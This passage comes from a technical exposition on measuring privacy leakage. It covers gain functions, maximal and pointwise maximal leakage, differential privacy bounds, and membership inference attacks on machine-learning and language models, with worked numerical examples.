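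The theorem only partly helps an analyst who prefers the difference to the ratio. Issa and colleagues show that, for any function U, the chance of a correct guess rises by at most 1 − 1/C, which is one third for the survey. The exact maximum is much harder to find. Alvim and colleagues prove that, even for an attacker who guesses the secret itself, deciding whether the largest difference over all priors exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for large tables.

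Averaging over outputs also means that the capacity can be small even when a rare output reveals the secret completely. This is why Saeidian and colleagues measure the leakage of each output separately.

### Rewarding the probability of a correct guess

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) keeps the attacker who wants to guess U but changes the reward. The attacker assigns a probability to each possible value of U, as if about to guess at random with those probabilities. If the attacker gave the true value probability t, the gain is g(t).

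This g takes a single number, the probability placed on the truth, so unlike a general g(x,w) it can't make one secret more valuable than another or reward a near miss. It is still a special case of g(x,w), in which the guess w is a whole list of probabilities, so the Miracle Theorem applies when g is non-negative. But Kurri and colleagues fix g and look for the worst U, whereas the theorem takes the worst case over gain functions as well.

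For many choices of g, the answer is again maximal leakage. Kurri and colleagues prove this for any non-negative g that satisfies three conditions: g(0) = 0, the slope at zero is positive and finite, and the curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Examples are 1 − (1 − t)² and sin t. Splitting helps explain the result. If U has very many equally likely values, the attacker can spread the guess over many of them, so that all the probabilities are tiny. Close to zero, such a curve is almost a straight line, so the attacker's gain is roughly proportional to the chance of being right. A designer who knows only that g meets these conditions can therefore minimise the same sum.

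The gain 1 + t fails the first condition because even the worst guess gains 1. For two secrets and two outputs, Kurri and colleagues find that the largest ratio is (1 + p·C) / (1 + p), where p is the probability of the rarer secret. In the survey this is 1.15 / 1.1, or about 1.05, and it would rise to 1.17 if half the population had the disease. Finer splitting doesn't help this attacker, because it shrinks the part of the gain that depends on the guess but leaves the guaranteed 1 unchanged.

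Maximal α-leakage uses another family of gains, with a parameter α that describes how the attacker guesses. Liao, Kosut and colleagues (2019), in *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, introduced it. For α above 1, the gain is

g(t) = α/(α − 1) · t^((α−1)/α),

and the measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio, multiplied by α/(α − 1). The attacker does best by assigning probabilities in proportion to P(x)^α. After a survey report of "diseased", an attacker who wants to guess the respondent's status and has α = 2 gives the disease a probability of 0.1, although its posterior probability is 0.25. As α grows, the attacker puts almost everything on the likeliest value.

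The measure is Shannon's at α = 1 and becomes maximal leakage at α = ∞, where the gain is t. For the survey, the value at α = 2 is about 0.32 bits, below the maximal leakage of 0.58. The two values differ, even though the gain at α = 2 is concave and starts at zero, because its slope at zero is infinite. That gain is 2√t, so a probability of one in a million already earns a thousandth of the full reward, and splitting values more finely never makes the curve look straight. Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024), in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, also interpret maximal α-leakage in terms of the average number of guesses an attacker needs.

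### When one mechanism is safer for everyone

A lower capacity doesn't make a mechanism safer against every attacker, as Smith's two programs from the previous section show. The first publishes the secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise publishes a 1, and its capacity is 2^61 + 1. The second publishes the secret's last nine bits, and its capacity is only 512. Yet for an attacker who wants exactly those nine bits, the second program multiplies the chance of success by 512, from 1/512 to certainty, while the first multiplies it by 65.

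Mechanism A leaks no more than mechanism B under every prior and gain function if and only if A is the same as running B and then post-processing its output. Alvim and colleagues call this the Coriaceous Theorem.

One direction is easy to prove. An attacker who sees B's output can do the post-processing themselves, so A's output can't be more useful to them. Suppose the health agency flips each survey report with probability 0.3 before publishing it. A published report is then truthful with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A survey in which respondents themselves tell the truth with probability 0.6 has the same table as these published reports, so it is at least as safe as the original survey for every respondent and against every attacker.

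The converse was a conjecture until McIver and colleagues proved it in 2014. We can see why it holds by treating each mechanism's table as a point in space. The tables that post-processing can produce from B form a convex set, a shape without dents or holes. If A lies outside this set, a flat surface separates A from the set. The equation of that surface has a coefficient for each pair of a secret and an output of A. These coefficients, raised by a constant if any are negative, form a gain function whose guesses are A's outputs. With a uniform prior, an attacker with this gain function does better with A than with B.

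Neither of Smith's programs passes the test against the other, because the last nine bits don't determine the whole number and a published 1 doesn't determine the last nine bits. An analyst choosing between such mechanisms must either settle for comparing worst cases or decide which attackers matter.

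## How much can one particular output help any attacker?

A small Bayes capacity is little comfort to somebody whose data happen to produce a revealing output. Saeidian and colleagues show this with two mechanisms for a secret that has three equally likely values, a, b and c. One table is lopsided and the other is symmetric:

| Secret | Lopsided: output 1 | Lopsided: output 2 | Lopsided: output 3 | Symmetric: output 1 | Symmetric: output 2 | Symmetric: output 3 |
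|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Both mechanisms have a Bayes capacity of 2, the sum of the largest entry in each column, so both have a maximal leakage of log 2. But in the lopsided mechanism, only secret c can produce output 3, so anyone who sees that output knows the secret. No output of the symmetric mechanism raises the probability of any secret above 2/3.

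The lopsided mechanism produces output 3 only one time in six, so the average gives that output a weight of one sixth. Saeidian and colleagues think averaging may not be good enough in fields with strict requirements, such as health care. They want designers to decide for each application whether a rare but revealing output is acceptable, which requires measuring the leakage of each output.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

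Take one output y. For a given gain function, we can divide the expected gain of the attacker's best guess after seeing y by the expected gain of the best guess without it. Pointwise maximal leakage (PML) is the logarithm of the largest such ratio over all non-negative gain functions:

PML(y) = log of the maximum, over all g, of [max over w of Σ P(x|y) · g(x,w)] / [max over w of Σ P(x) · g(x,w)].

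As with the Bayes capacity, the answer turns out to be simple:

PML(y) = log of the maximum, over all secrets x with P(x) > 0, of P(x|y) / P(x).

By Bayes' rule, P(x|y) / P(x) equals P(y|x) / P(y), so its largest value over x is the largest entry in the column of y divided by the overall probability of y. Information theorists call this maximum the Rényi divergence of order infinity of the posterior from the prior.

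The proof is short. Let R be the largest value of P(x|y) / P(x).

1. By the definition of R, P(x|y) ≤ R · P(x) for every secret x.
2. Since no gain is negative, we can multiply both sides by g(x,w) and add over the secrets. This gives Σ P(x|y) · g(x,w) ≤ R · Σ P(x) · g(x,w) for every guess w.
3. The right-hand side is at most R times the prior vulnerability. This holds for every guess, including the best one after y, so no gain function can produce a ratio above R.
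4. To reach R, let x* be the secret with the largest ratio, and give the attacker a single possible guess, "the secret is x*", which gains 1 if true and 0 if false. The expected gain is P(x*) before the output and P(x*|y) after it, so the ratio is exactly R.

The gain function in step 4 depends on the output, but the fair-odds gain from the previous section, which pays 1/P(x) for correctly naming x, reaches the maximum for every output. With this gain, every guess has an expected gain of 1 before the output is seen, and the best guess after seeing y has an expected gain of R. Since this one gain function is the worst case for all outputs, the average of R over outputs is the Bayes capacity.

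The lopsided mechanism's outputs have ratios of 2, 1.5 and 3 and probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the average ratio is 2. Every output of the symmetric mechanism has a ratio of 2. The average therefore also does not show that output 2 of the lopsided mechanism leaks less than any output of the symmetric one.

### The survey, one report at a time

For the disease survey, the exact-guess gain and the worst gain give these ratios:

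| Report | Probability of this report | Ratio for the exact-guess gain | Largest ratio for any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diseased" | 0.3 | 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 |
| "Healthy" | 0.7 | 0.964 / 0.9 = 1.07 | 0.964 / 0.9 = 1.07 |
| Average | | 1 | 1.5 |

The averages in the last row are the exact-guess leakage and the Bayes capacity from earlier sections. The PML is 1.32 bits for "diseased" and 0.10 bits for "healthy", with an average of 0.47 bits. The maximal leakage is higher, at 0.58 bits, because it is the logarithm of the average ratio, 1.5, rather than the average of the logarithms.

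The figure is only 1.07 because the attackers who benefit from a report of "healthy" are those who gain when the person is healthy, and they already had a 90% chance of being right. The report cuts the probability of disease by almost two thirds, so an attacker who gains only when the person has the disease is worse off.

Unlike maximal leakage, PML depends on how likely each secret was beforehand. If half the population had the disease, either report would have a ratio of 1.5. If only 1% had it, a report of "diseased" would have a ratio of 2.94, and the ratio approaches 3 as the disease becomes rarer. Anyone who states a PML must therefore state the prior too. Saeidian and colleagues argue that priors are often public or possible to estimate, as with population density maps for location data.

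### Turning gains into guesses about a fact

Issa and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to guess a possibly random function U of the secret. For a single output y, the leakage is the chance of guessing U correctly after seeing y, divided by the chance without seeing it. The equivalence with gain functions from the previous section also holds for single outputs, and Saeidian and colleagues prove it by constructing each kind of attacker from the other.

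To turn U into a gain function, let the possible guesses be the values of U, and let the gain from guessing u when the secret is x be P(u|x), the probability that this secret leads to that value. The expected gain of a guess is then the probability that it is right.

The other direction uses a more general version of the splitting trick. We divide all gains by the largest one, so that none exceeds 1. For a given output, only two guesses matter, the best one before the output and the best one after it. If they are the same guess w, we split each secret x into values of U that each have probability g(x,w) given x, with a smaller piece left over if necessary. All secrets with a positive gain share the same first value. The attacker does best by guessing that value, and is right with probability equal to the expected gain of w.

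If the two guesses differ, U begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, the split is based on the gains of one guess, and on tails, on the gains of the other. The two splits use separate values. The coin halves both chances of success, so their ratio doesn't change. U maps a secret that has zero gain under a guess to one of many extra values, each too unlikely to be worth guessing.

Take the attacker who gains 5 from correctly identifying a diseased person and 1 from correctly identifying a healthy one. The best guess is "healthy" before the report and "diseased" after a report of "diseased", and the expected gain rises from 0.9 to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, a ratio of 1.39. Dividing the gains by 5 leaves 1 and 0.2. Now imagine a clinic that tosses a coin for each person and hands out a ticket:

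- On heads, a diseased person gets ticket A, and a healthy person gets one of 100 filler tickets at random.
- On tails, a healthy person gets one of five tickets, B1 to B5, at random, and a diseased person gets one of another 100 filler tickets.

Before the report, an attacker's best guess at the ticket is B1, which is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. After a report of "diseased", the best guess is ticket A, which is right with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The ratio is again 1.39.

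No clinic works like this, but the construction matters for interpreting PML. PML can be read as a limit on how well an attacker can guess facts or as a limit on an attacker's gain, and the two readings are equally strict. Readers who distrust arbitrary payoffs can use the first, and those who find random tickets artificial can use the second.

### Why earlier researchers gave up on single outputs

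Espinoza and Smith (2013), in *Min-entropy as a resource*, considered measuring the leakage of each output with the exact-guess gain, but decided against it. Saeidian and colleagues recount two reasons, one of which is that the leakage can be negative. In the survey, a report of "diseased" has a ratio of 0.83, which gives a leakage of about −0.26 bits.

Other measures for a single output have the same problem. Soares and colleagues repeat an example by Bielova in which the secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. A program prints "a" if the secret is 00 and "b" otherwise. After "b", the attacker knows that the first bit is 1, but the two remaining values are equally likely, so the Shannon entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. The leakage, measured by the drop in entropy, is −0.33 bits. The attacker's chance of guessing the exact secret also falls, from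 7/8 to 1/2.

Taking the worst case over gain functions removes this problem. The prior and the posterior both add up to 1, so at least one secret has a posterior-to-prior ratio of 1 or more. PML is therefore never negative. In Bielova's example, the probability of 10 rises from 1/16 to 1/2, a ratio of 8, so the PML of "b" is 3 bits.

This answers the objection for an analyst who wants to cover all attackers, but not for one who cares about a particular attacker and a particular output, because the ratio for a fixed gain function can still fall below 1. That second analyst needs a different remedy, such as Soares and colleagues' proposal to score the old and new guesses against the same updated probabilities.

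The other objection is that publishers might use the measure to discard outputs that leak too much, and the decision to discard them can itself reveal something about the secret. Suppose the publisher of the lopsided mechanism never releases output 3, and reruns the mechanism until another output appears. Secret c then always leads to output 2. The column for output 2 changes from 0, 1/2, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 1, and its ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. Publishing nothing in place of output 3 would be worse, because an attacker who saw no output could identify secret c as surely as from output 3.

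Saeidian and colleagues agree that such policies can leak, but argue that a good policy depends on knowing how much each output leaks. The example supports them if the publisher recalculates the leakage with the discarding rule as part of the mechanism. Under the new rule, outputs 1 and 2 both have a ratio of 2, and no output reveals the secret. The Bayes capacity is still 2, so a publisher looking only at the average would see no improvement.

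### Basic properties

PML lies between 0 and the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest prior probability of any secret. It is 0 only when every secret is equally likely to produce the output. It reaches the upper limit only when the output proves that the secret is one of the least likely values. In the survey, the ratio can be at most 1 / 0.1 = 10, and it would reach 10 only if the output proved that the person has the disease.

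If the mechanism uses no randomness, the PML of an output y is −log P(y). Each secret either always or never produces y, so the largest entry in the column is 1 and the ratio is 1 / P(y). The first of Smith's two programs for a 64-bit secret publishes a 1 seven times in eight, which leaks log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, and otherwise publishes the secret, which leaks all 64 bits. The second leaks 9 bits every time. These figures describe the difference between the programs better than their Bayes capacities do.

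Rare outputs leak more because PML compares the attacker's new beliefs with the old ones. Saeidian and colleagues describe the attacker as "more surprised" by them. If the health agency published everyone's true status, the ratio would be 10 for a diseased person but only 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, for a healthy one. By this measure, publishing a healthy person's true status leaks less than a randomised report of "diseased", which has a ratio of 2.5 and may be false. That makes sense if leakage means what the attacker gained from the output, but PML can be low even when the output reveals the secret.

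**Pre-processing.** An output leaks no more about any function of the secret, fixed or random, than about the secret. The ratio for a value of the function is a weighted average of the ratios for the secrets that lead to it, so it can't exceed the largest of those ratios. In the earlier example with five equally likely people, an output that reveals that the name has four letters identifies Paul. The ratio is 5 for the person's identity but 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, for the person's gender. Similarly, if a mechanism works from a summary of the data, its output leaks no more about the full data than about the summary.

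**Post-processing.** Further computation can't raise the PML of any output above the highest PML among the original outputs, but it can replace a particular output with one that leaks more. In the earlier example where the agency flips each survey report with probability 0.3, the ratio for a published "diseased" is 0.6 / 0.42, or 1.43. A report of "healthy" has a ratio of only 1.07 before this step, so flipping it to "diseased" raises the ratio to 1.43. The highest ratio still falls from 2.5 to 1.43.

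Post-processing can also lower the leakage of one output without lowering the maximum. Soares and colleagues describe a company that answers whether a database contains a case of a disease and tells the truth with probability 2/3. Its engineers add a second step that changes "yes" to "no" half the time. If both answers were equally likely at first, the ratio for a final "no" falls from 4/3 to 10/9. The ratio for a final "yes" stays at 4/3 because the second step never creates a "yes" and removes true and false ones at the same rate.

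Soares and colleagues use this case to warn against comparing single runs. Suppose the true answer is "no", the first step changes it to "yes", and the second changes it back. An attacker who sees the intermediate "yes" guesses wrong, while one who sees only the final "no" guesses right. The second step is safe on average, but it helps the attacker in this run.

**Composition.** If an attacker sees two outputs, y and z, their joint PML is at most the PML of z plus the PML of y for an attacker who has already seen z. Equivalently, the joint ratio is at most the product of the two corresponding ratios. Suppose a survey respondent answers twice, with separate coin flips, and both reports are "diseased". The probability of disease rises from 0.1 to 0.25 after the first report and to 0.5 after the second, so the ratios are 2.5 and 2. Their product, 5, equals the joint ratio. The second ratio is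 2 rather than 2.5 because the first report has already raised the attacker's prior to 0.25. A later section covers such side information.

The joint PML can also be far below this limit. If the first report is "diseased" and the second is "healthy", the probability of disease returns to 0.1. The joint ratio is then 1, although the limit is 2.5 × 1.2 = 3. The joint ratio equals the limit only when the same secret has the largest ratio at both steps.

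### Continuous data

The formulas so far assume that the secret has a finite number of possible values. If the secret can be any real number, such as a person's exact blood pressure, each value may have probability zero, and P(x|y) / P(x) becomes zero divided by zero.

Issa and colleagues had already extended maximal leakage to such secrets, using an attacker who guesses a U with finitely many values. In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage on General Alphabets*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) consider that set-up too narrow for continuous data, because an attacker may want a close estimate, with a gain that shrinks as the squared error grows. They therefore build the general definition on gain functions. It allows any set of guesses and any non-negative gain function, provided that the prior vulnerability is finite and a technical condition called measurability holds. *A Tight Context-aware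 Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) uses the same general definition.

The answer is again the largest ratio of posterior to prior, computed with probability densities instead of probabilities. The PML is infinite if some set of values had probability zero before the attacker saw the output and has positive probability afterward.

The upper limit follows from the same argument as before, with integrals in place of sums. Showing that an attacker can reach it takes more work, because a gain of 1/P(x) is undefined when P(x) is zero. Saeidian and colleagues instead divide the secrets into groups within which the ratios of posterior to prior differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is any small positive number. The attacker names a group and gains 1 divided by the group's prior probability if the secret is in it. Before the output, every such guess has an expected gain of 1. After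 the output, the best guess has an expected gain within a factor of e^ε of the largest ratio, and making ε smaller brings it as close to that ratio as one likes.

With infinitely many possible secrets, there may be no smallest prior probability, and so no general upper limit on PML. Suppose the secret X and the added noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ratio for an output y is then

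√2 · e^(y²/4).

The ratio is 1.4 for an output of 0, 3.8 for an output of 2, and 77 for an output of 4. Outputs far from zero leak more because they are evidence for values of the secret that the attacker had considered very unlikely.

The average of this ratio over all outputs is infinite, so the maximal leakage is too. But the output is usually close to zero, and the ratio stays below 10 about 95% of the time. Saeidian and colleagues see this as an advantage of measuring each output separately, because a designer can still limit the probability of high leakage even when the average is infinite. A later section discusses such guarantees.

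The infinite average comes from the range of the secret as well as from the noise. If the secret is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the ratio is

2 / (1 + e^(−|y − 1/2|/σ²)).

The factor by which an output multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the secret is 1 when the output is exactly halfway between the two values, and approaches 2 as the output moves away from the midpoint in either direction. It never exceeds 2, because the attacker already had an even chance of guessing correctly.

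## How are membership and attribute inference written as gain functions?

To model membership inference, Saeidian and colleagues let the secret X be the whole dataset and divide all possible datasets into those with Alice's record and those without it. The attacker guesses "in" or "out" and gains 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. If π is the total probability of the datasets that contain her record, the prior vulnerability is the larger of π and 1 − π.

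Suppose a study picks two of four patients, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan, with all six pairs equally likely, and publishes how many of the two smoke. Of the four, only Alice and Bob smoke.

| Published number | Probability | Possible pairs | Chance that Alice took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | Alice and Bob | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | Alice or Bob, with Carol or Dan | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/6 | Carol and Dan | 0 |

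The prior vulnerability is 1/2. The output reveals whether Alice is a member with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves an even chance, so the posterior vulnerability is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and the ratio of posterior to prior is 4/3. The count is deterministic and has three possible values, so its Bayes capacity is 3. Alice's membership leaks much less than that because the attacker doesn't know who else took part. For example, when the published count is 1, the smoker could just as well be Bob.

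The same method works for a list of k people. A guess is a string of k answers, and the gain is the number of correct ones. Because this gain is a sum, the attacker does best by choosing the likelier answer for each person separately. For Alice and Bob, the expected number of correct answers rises from 1 to 4/3. If the attacker gains only when both answers are right, the same output helps more, doubling the chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3, because a published 1 means that exactly one of the two took part. If one person matters more to the attacker, a correct answer about that person can earn a larger reward.

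### Guessing a field of a record

For attribute inference, let X be one person's record and let f(x) be the field the attacker wants, such as the diagnosis. The gain is 1 if the guess equals f(x) and 0 otherwise. If the field is a salary, the gain might instead be 1 for any guess within $5,000 of the true value. If the attacker already knows the person's age and postcode, the prior is the distribution of the field among people with that age and postcode.

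An output never leaks more about a function of the record, such as a single field, than about the record itself. A limit on the record's PML therefore also limits the leakage about every field, including fields that nobody thought to protect.

### Advantage and Bayes security

Researchers who attack machine learning models usually report the attacker's advantage. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, define a general version of it for the exact-guess gain:

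advantage = (posterior vulnerability − prior vulnerability) / (1 − prior vulnerability).

This is the additive leakage divided by its largest possible value. In the smoking study, it is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3. When the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, it equals twice the success rate minus 1.

Bayes security is 1 minus the largest advantage over all priors, so a value of 1 means the mechanism leaks nothing. The worst prior always makes two secrets equally likely and rules out the rest. In the disease survey, an attacker with a prior of 0.1 has no advantage, but one with a prior of 0.5 is right 75% of the time and has an advantage of 0.5. The survey's Bayes security is therefore 0.5.

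For a secret with two possible values, Bayes security adds no information beyond the Bayes capacity C. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, so C, the sum of the largest entries in each column, equals 1 plus the largest advantage. For the survey, C is 1.5 and the largest advantage is 0.5. When the secret has more than two possible values, the two measures can differ widely. A program that publishes one bit of a long password has a capacity of only 2, but its Bayes security is 0 because its output perfectly distinguishes some pairs of passwords.

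Cherubin and colleagues define membership inference slightly differently from Saeidian and colleagues, with an attacker who knows the rest of the dataset and has to say which of several candidate records completes it. Knowing the rest of the dataset makes the attacker much stronger. In the smoking study, someone who knew that Bob took part with either Alice or Carol could tell from the published number which of them it was.

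### How the reward sets the threshold

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies as being in the data, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly identifies as members. When the target is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, the attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

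Now let the attacker gain a for correctly saying "in" and b for correctly saying "out". After an output y, saying "in" has the higher expected gain if a · π · P(y|in) > b · (1 − π) · P(y|out), which is the same as

P(y|in) / P(y|out) > b(1 − π) / (aπ).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the output is with the record than without it. The attacker's prior and rewards affect only the threshold on the right. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate. Each choice of rewards therefore gives a point on the best possible trade-off curve between false positives and false negatives.

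Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, work out this curve for a mechanism that publishes the averages of many independent attributes over n records. In large datasets, it depends on a single score for each record: the record's squared distance from the population average, with each attribute measured in standard deviations, divided by n. The score of a typical record is the number of attributes divided by the number of records. For a record with a score of 1 and an even prior, the curve includes these points:

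| Reward for a correct "out", if a correct "in" earns 1 | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.6% |

The attacker in the last row rarely guesses "in" but is usually right when it does. A penalty of 10 for each wrong "in" would lead to the same guesses as a reward of 10 for each correct "out".

People with unusual records are easier to detect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best attack detects a record with a score of 1 about 9% of the time and one with a score of 4 about 37% of the time. This difference would not show in an average over all records.

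Attacks with the same advantage can also differ in how much they reveal about individual members. An attack that flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members as members has an advantage of 0.1. So does one that flags 10% of members and no non-members, but everyone the second attack flags is certainly in the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended in 2022 that researchers report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Bayes security also limits this rate, since the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the largest advantage, but the limit is loose when false positives are rare. For one set of training parameters, Cherubin and colleagues limit the true-positive rate to 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, while a slower and more exact method gives a limit of 1.2%.

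### When a general limit is too weak

A leakage limit of log 2 means no attacker's expected gain can more than double. This rules out nothing for a membership question with even odds, since the success rate starts at 50% and can't exceed 100%. But the limit is useful if only one person in 1,000 is a member, because the probability of membership can rise to at most 0.2%.

Differential privacy (DP) raises the same problem. If ε limits the ratio between P(y|in) and P(y|out) in both directions, no attacker's gain can grow by more than a factor of e^ε. For an even bet, that factor is empty once ε reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. A bound by Humphries and colleagues, which Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, include in their survey, uses both directions:

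advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With δ = 0, the best case for the attacker is a true-positive rate of e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and a false-positive rate of 1 / (1 + e^ε). The disease survey, where e^ε = 3, reaches this limit.

| ε | Success on an even bet, using only the factor e^ε | Largest advantage | Largest success on an even bet | Largest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
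| 0.5 | 82% | 0.24 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | no limit | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | no limit | 0.96 | 98% | 55% |

The last column is e^ε times 1%. The general factor therefore limits confident accusations well even at ε = 1, where it is useless for an even bet. At ε = 4, the guarantee is weak against both kinds of attacker, although the mechanism may leak less than the guarantee allows.

For attribute inference, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues measure the difference between the attacker's success on people in the dataset and on people drawn from the population. This removes what general patterns would reveal about anyone. If a field has m equally likely values and the attacker knows all the other records, they prove that the difference is at most the smaller of (e^ε − 1)/m and (m − 1)/m times the advantage bound above. For ten values and ε = 1, the limit is 0.17.

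### Leakage about one entry

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage*, propose a measure of membership privacy that covers all gain functions. They assume an informed adversary, who knows every record except the target's. Once the other records are fixed, the mechanism becomes a table with one row for each possible value of the missing record. The entrywise leakage is the logarithm of that table's Bayes capacity:

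entrywise leakage = log Σ max P(y | d*, known records), taking the maximum over possible values d* of the missing record and adding over outputs y.

The measure limits how much the output helps with any question about the missing record, so it covers attribute inference as well.

They apply it to PATE, a way of training a model on sensitive data. It splits the data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label of a new example, and the system adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and picks the label with the highest noisy count. A "student" model then learns from these labels. The missing record can change only one teacher's vote. If the noise has scale 1/γ, each label leaks at most γ nats about the record, and k labels leak at most kγ.

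With γ = 0.1, this general limit passes log 2, or 0.69 nats, at the seventh label, and from then on it rules out nothing for a yes-or-no question with even odds. But the limit assumes the worst possible votes, and a label leaks less when the teachers agree. For example, if the 100 known votes split 90, 5, 5 and 0 across four classes, each label leaks at most about 0.001 nats. At that rate, it would take about 660 labels to reach log 2.

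### A direct bound for DP-SGD

Cherubin and colleagues calculate Bayes security directly for DP-SGD, the training method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise, without going through ε. Their attacker sees the model after every step. The argument has four steps:

1. The worst case involves only two candidate records, each equally likely.
2. Seeing the target's noisy gradients directly is at least as useful as seeing the model, because the attacker knows all the other records.
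3. Each step includes the target with probability p, so the noisy gradients follow a complicated mixture of normal distributions. A single normal distribution approximates this mixture if the noise is large enough.
4. The largest advantage is then the total variation distance between two normal distributions, which has a simple formula.

For T steps with noise level σ, the advantage is at most about erf(p√T / (√2σ)), the probability that a standard normal variable lies within p√T/σ of zero. For the run in the first section, with 10,000 steps, σ = 4 and 1% of the data in each group, this limits the advantage to about 0.20, or 60% success on an even bet. With that run's ε of 1.26, the general bound allows an advantage of 0.56, even though that ε covers only adding or removing a record, a smaller change than the replacement that Cherubin and colleagues consider.

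The formula is approximate, and the error term in its proof can exceed 1 for ordinary training runs, so the better evidence for it is numerical. With p = 0.001, Cherubin and colleagues find that the formula differs from a slower, near-exact calculation by at most 0.01 when σ is at least 1 and training makes up to 50 passes through the data. They advise against using it for smaller σ.

Attribute inference can be much harder than membership inference, because changing one field may barely change a record's gradient. No better bound holds for all data, since changing a field could in principle reverse the gradient. Cherubin and colleagues therefore measure the effect during training by trying every value of the field for every example. On a dataset of customers' purchases, the bound on the attacker's success against their best model is 57% for guessing membership, when both answers are equally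 likely, and 51% for guessing whether a customer bought a particular item. On a US census dataset, the bounds are closer, at 56% for membership and 53% for age. Publishing the attribute bound can reveal who was in the data, though not anyone's attribute.

### Estimating the likelihood ratio

These bounds hold for every attacker, but most companies train models without such guarantees, so researchers run attacks on those models and measure how well the attacks work. Nobody can calculate P(y|in) and P(y|out) for a large network, so the attacker has to estimate them.

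The best-known method is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. As *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) explains, the attacker trains reference models with and without the target record and notes each model's confidence p in the record's correct label. The quantity log(p/(1 − p)) roughly follows a normal distribution, so the attacker fits a normal curve to the values from each group of models. The ratio of the two curves' heights at the target model's value estimates the likelihood ratio.

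This takes a lot of computation. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) reports that LiRA is close to random guessing with only two reference models, while RMIA, a later attack, needs one to four to match its usual results.

### Results on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at a much larger scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. For models that saw each text once, with the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC was at most 0.70, and only 0.55 for the largest model. Repetition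 made the attack stronger, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten.

Attacks that use only the target model need less compute, but their published results have often been misleading. Many benchmarks took members from before a cutoff date and non-members from after it, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by two attacks. One of them compares how well the model predicts a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

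Even matched groups can differ in how predictable their texts are. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed this difference with a randomised experiment. They repeated a training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the chunks. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they inserted one chosen by coin flip. The model from the developer's original run, which was not trained on the inserted documents, served as a comparison.

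For new documents inserted once, the compression attack's AUC was only 0.517, and no attack without a reference model exceeded 0.57. Comparing the model with its twin gave an AUC of 0.767. A real attacker wouldn't have the twin, but comparing the model with one trained on the original data in a different order gave 0.745. Even with the twin, the attack identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

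Whether such an accusation is believable depends on the prior. At that threshold, 79% of the accused documents are members when half of all candidates are, but only 17% when one candidate in 20 is, and 0.8% when one in 500 is.

Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source and the twin as reference, the attack detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. It detected more papers when they were repeated: 6% with one copy, 41% with four and 79% with eight, although these are rough figures from about 100 pairs at each level.

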